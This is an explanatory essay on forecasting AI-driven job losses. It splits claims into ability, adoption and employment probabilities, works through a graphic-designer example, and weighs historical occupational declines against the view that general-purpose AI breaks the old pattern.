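The use of AI is much less impressive than its ability. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Similarly, more British architects have tried AI than rely on it.

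In July 2026 Fortune reported that Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, had found no material rise in American unemployment caused by AI. That was a little over a year into the five-year period of Amodei's unemployment forecast, which runs to 2030, so the finding doesn't refute it.

The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of harm to beginners. If 300,000 young people failed to find a first job, the rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found the fall among young software developers in payroll data, also studied other occupations. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work by mid-2025. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University found that after American firms adopted generative AI, they employed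 fewer junior staff than other firms did, mainly because they hired fewer.

Danish evidence points the other way. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Their data end in 2024, before agents were in wide use, and an average over existing employees would not show people who never got hired. The American studies do cover hiring, but firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect it. The evidence for some loss of entry-level jobs is fairly good, but none yet suggests losses near half.

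### Splitting a claim and multiplying

A claim about jobs is easier to judge in stages.

1. Split it into ability, adoption and employment.
2. Give each part a resolution criterion and a date.
3. For each part, take a starting probability from a reference class.
4. Adjust that probability for measured progress.
5. Multiply the three. The second must be the chance of adoption if the ability arrives, and the third the chance of the employment effect if employers adopt.

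One example is the claim that by May 2034 AI will cut the number of salaried graphic designers in the United States by a quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 197,830 in May 2025, so the claim comes true if the Bureau counts fewer than about 148,000 in May 2034. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Part | Criterion | Due | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | An agent equals the professional on 80 per cent of the graphic-design projects in the Remote Labor Index | End of 2028 | 0.7 |
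| Adoption | Half of the employers of graphic designers use agents for most finished work | End of 2029 | 0.4 |
| Employment | The Bureau counts fewer than 148,000 | May 2034 | 0.5 |

The result is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14 per cent.

Claims about what AI can do should be judged more by measured progress than by old cases. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in eight months, which means the odds of success (projects passed for each one failed) rose about sevenfold. A score of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, a further 21-fold rise. Agents would reach that score in mid-2027 at the same pace, or in mid-2028 at half the pace. Two scores are a weak basis for a trend, part of the gain came from better test conditions, and graphic design may lag behind the average, so the estimate of 0.7 leaves considerable room for progress to fall short.

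Architects adopted CAD slowly. Six years after small offices could afford it, only a quarter of British architects' practices used it for two-dimensional drawing. AI is spreading faster, but most use is occasional, and the criterion allows only one year for adoption after the ability is due. Even a probability of 0.4 requires assuming that designers' employers will adopt AI much faster than architects adopted CAD in the 1980s.

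The employment part can draw on occupations that lost their main task to software or other new technology. The table shows each occupation's average rate of decline as a fall over five years.

| Occupation | Period | Fall over five years at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic process workers | 2004–14 | 42% |
| Desktop publishers | 2000–24 | 34% |
| Computer programmers | 2000–24 | 28% |
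| Bank tellers | 2008–23 | 16% |
| Typists | 1984–95 | 14% |
| Drafters | 1995–2025 | 9% |

Three of the six occupations shrank by a quarter or more, which gives a starting estimate of 0.5. That is probably too high, because people remember the occupations that shrank more readily than those that didn't. Cheaper design could also bring in more orders.

Adoption affects the result most in this example because it has the lowest probability. Raising it by ten percentage points lifts the result from 14 to 17.5 per cent, while the same increase gives 16.8 for employment and 16 for ability. Certainty about ability would raise the result to only 20 per cent, compared with 35 for certainty about adoption. News of a better model should therefore change an employment forecast less than it usually does, unless the model is also easier to adopt.

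The 14 per cent covers only the AI route to the outcome. Designers' jobs could also disappear because publishing shrinks or there is a recession. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this happening when the AI route fails, the total probability is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.1, or about 23 per cent.

### Does general-purpose AI belong with the older cases?

CAD, cash machines and desktop publishing may be the wrong comparisons for AI. Each took over only certain tasks, and displaced workers or their colleagues moved on to the tasks that remained. An AI that can learn most tasks could take over those too, along with the extra work that comes when lower prices bring in more orders. Growing demand would then no longer protect jobs.

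AI may also speed up its own development, which drawing software never did. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. If that happens, forecasts based on the past pace would be too slow for every kind of desk work, as they were for mathematics. More capable systems are also easier to adopt. An office that bought CAD had to replace its equipment and retrain its staff, but an agent can already use ordinary design programs and could learn a firm's habits from its files.

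On this view the three probabilities rise together. If ability is 0.95 and each of the others is 0.8, the designers' example comes to 61 per cent instead of 14.

Defenders of the old comparison can reply that adoption and demand set the pace even when ability is no longer the obstacle. MYCIN matched specialists in 1979, but no hospital used it routinely. Coding tools increased the amount of code developers wrote far more than the number of releases. Licensing, legal responsibility and clients' habits remain even if a machine is general. Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, at a company with strong reasons to use its own product. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest Claude "almost" a general intelligence, but only for work done on a computer, and points out that in most jobs such work is one task among many.

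The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strong for doctors and judges, whom law and payment rules protect, but weaker for designers. Customers began making their own pictures in 2022, whether or not design firms had adopted AI. A new firm with three employees and AI agents can also take business from an older firm that adopts AI slowly.

A reader who can't decide between the two views can take a weighted average of their estimates. A 30 per cent weight on the view that general-purpose AI breaks the old pattern makes the designers' estimate 0.3 × 0.61 + 0.7 × 0.14, or 28 per cent. Each further ten points of weight on that view adds nearly five points to the estimate, more than a ten-point change in any one of the original probabilities would, so knowing which evidence should shift the weight is useful.

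| Evidence to watch | If adoption and demand still set the pace | If general-purpose AI breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time between AI meeting the professional standard for a task and most employers handing the task over | Several years | Months |
| Finished products, such as software releases or building permits, where AI scores best | Rise slowly while drafts multiply | Rise as fast as the drafts |
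| Staff in those fields, outside a recession | Shift to other tasks, and numbers change by a few per cent a year | Fall by 10 per cent or more in a year, in several fields at once |
| New tasks that cheaper work creates | People do most of them | AI does them from the start |
| METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic in late 2027 | Still around 2, or lower | Well above 2 and rising |

The entries on staff and finished products deserve the most weight, because work can change quickly inside one laboratory and slowly everywhere else. The recent fall in the number of salaried graphic designers may be an early sign that the old pattern has broken, but that is only one field. Suppose that by 2028 staff numbers had fallen by a tenth within a year in three such fields, and that this was four times as likely if the old pattern had broken as if it had held. The 30 per cent weight on a break would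 then rise to 63 per cent, and the estimate for designers would rise from 28 per cent to 44 per cent.
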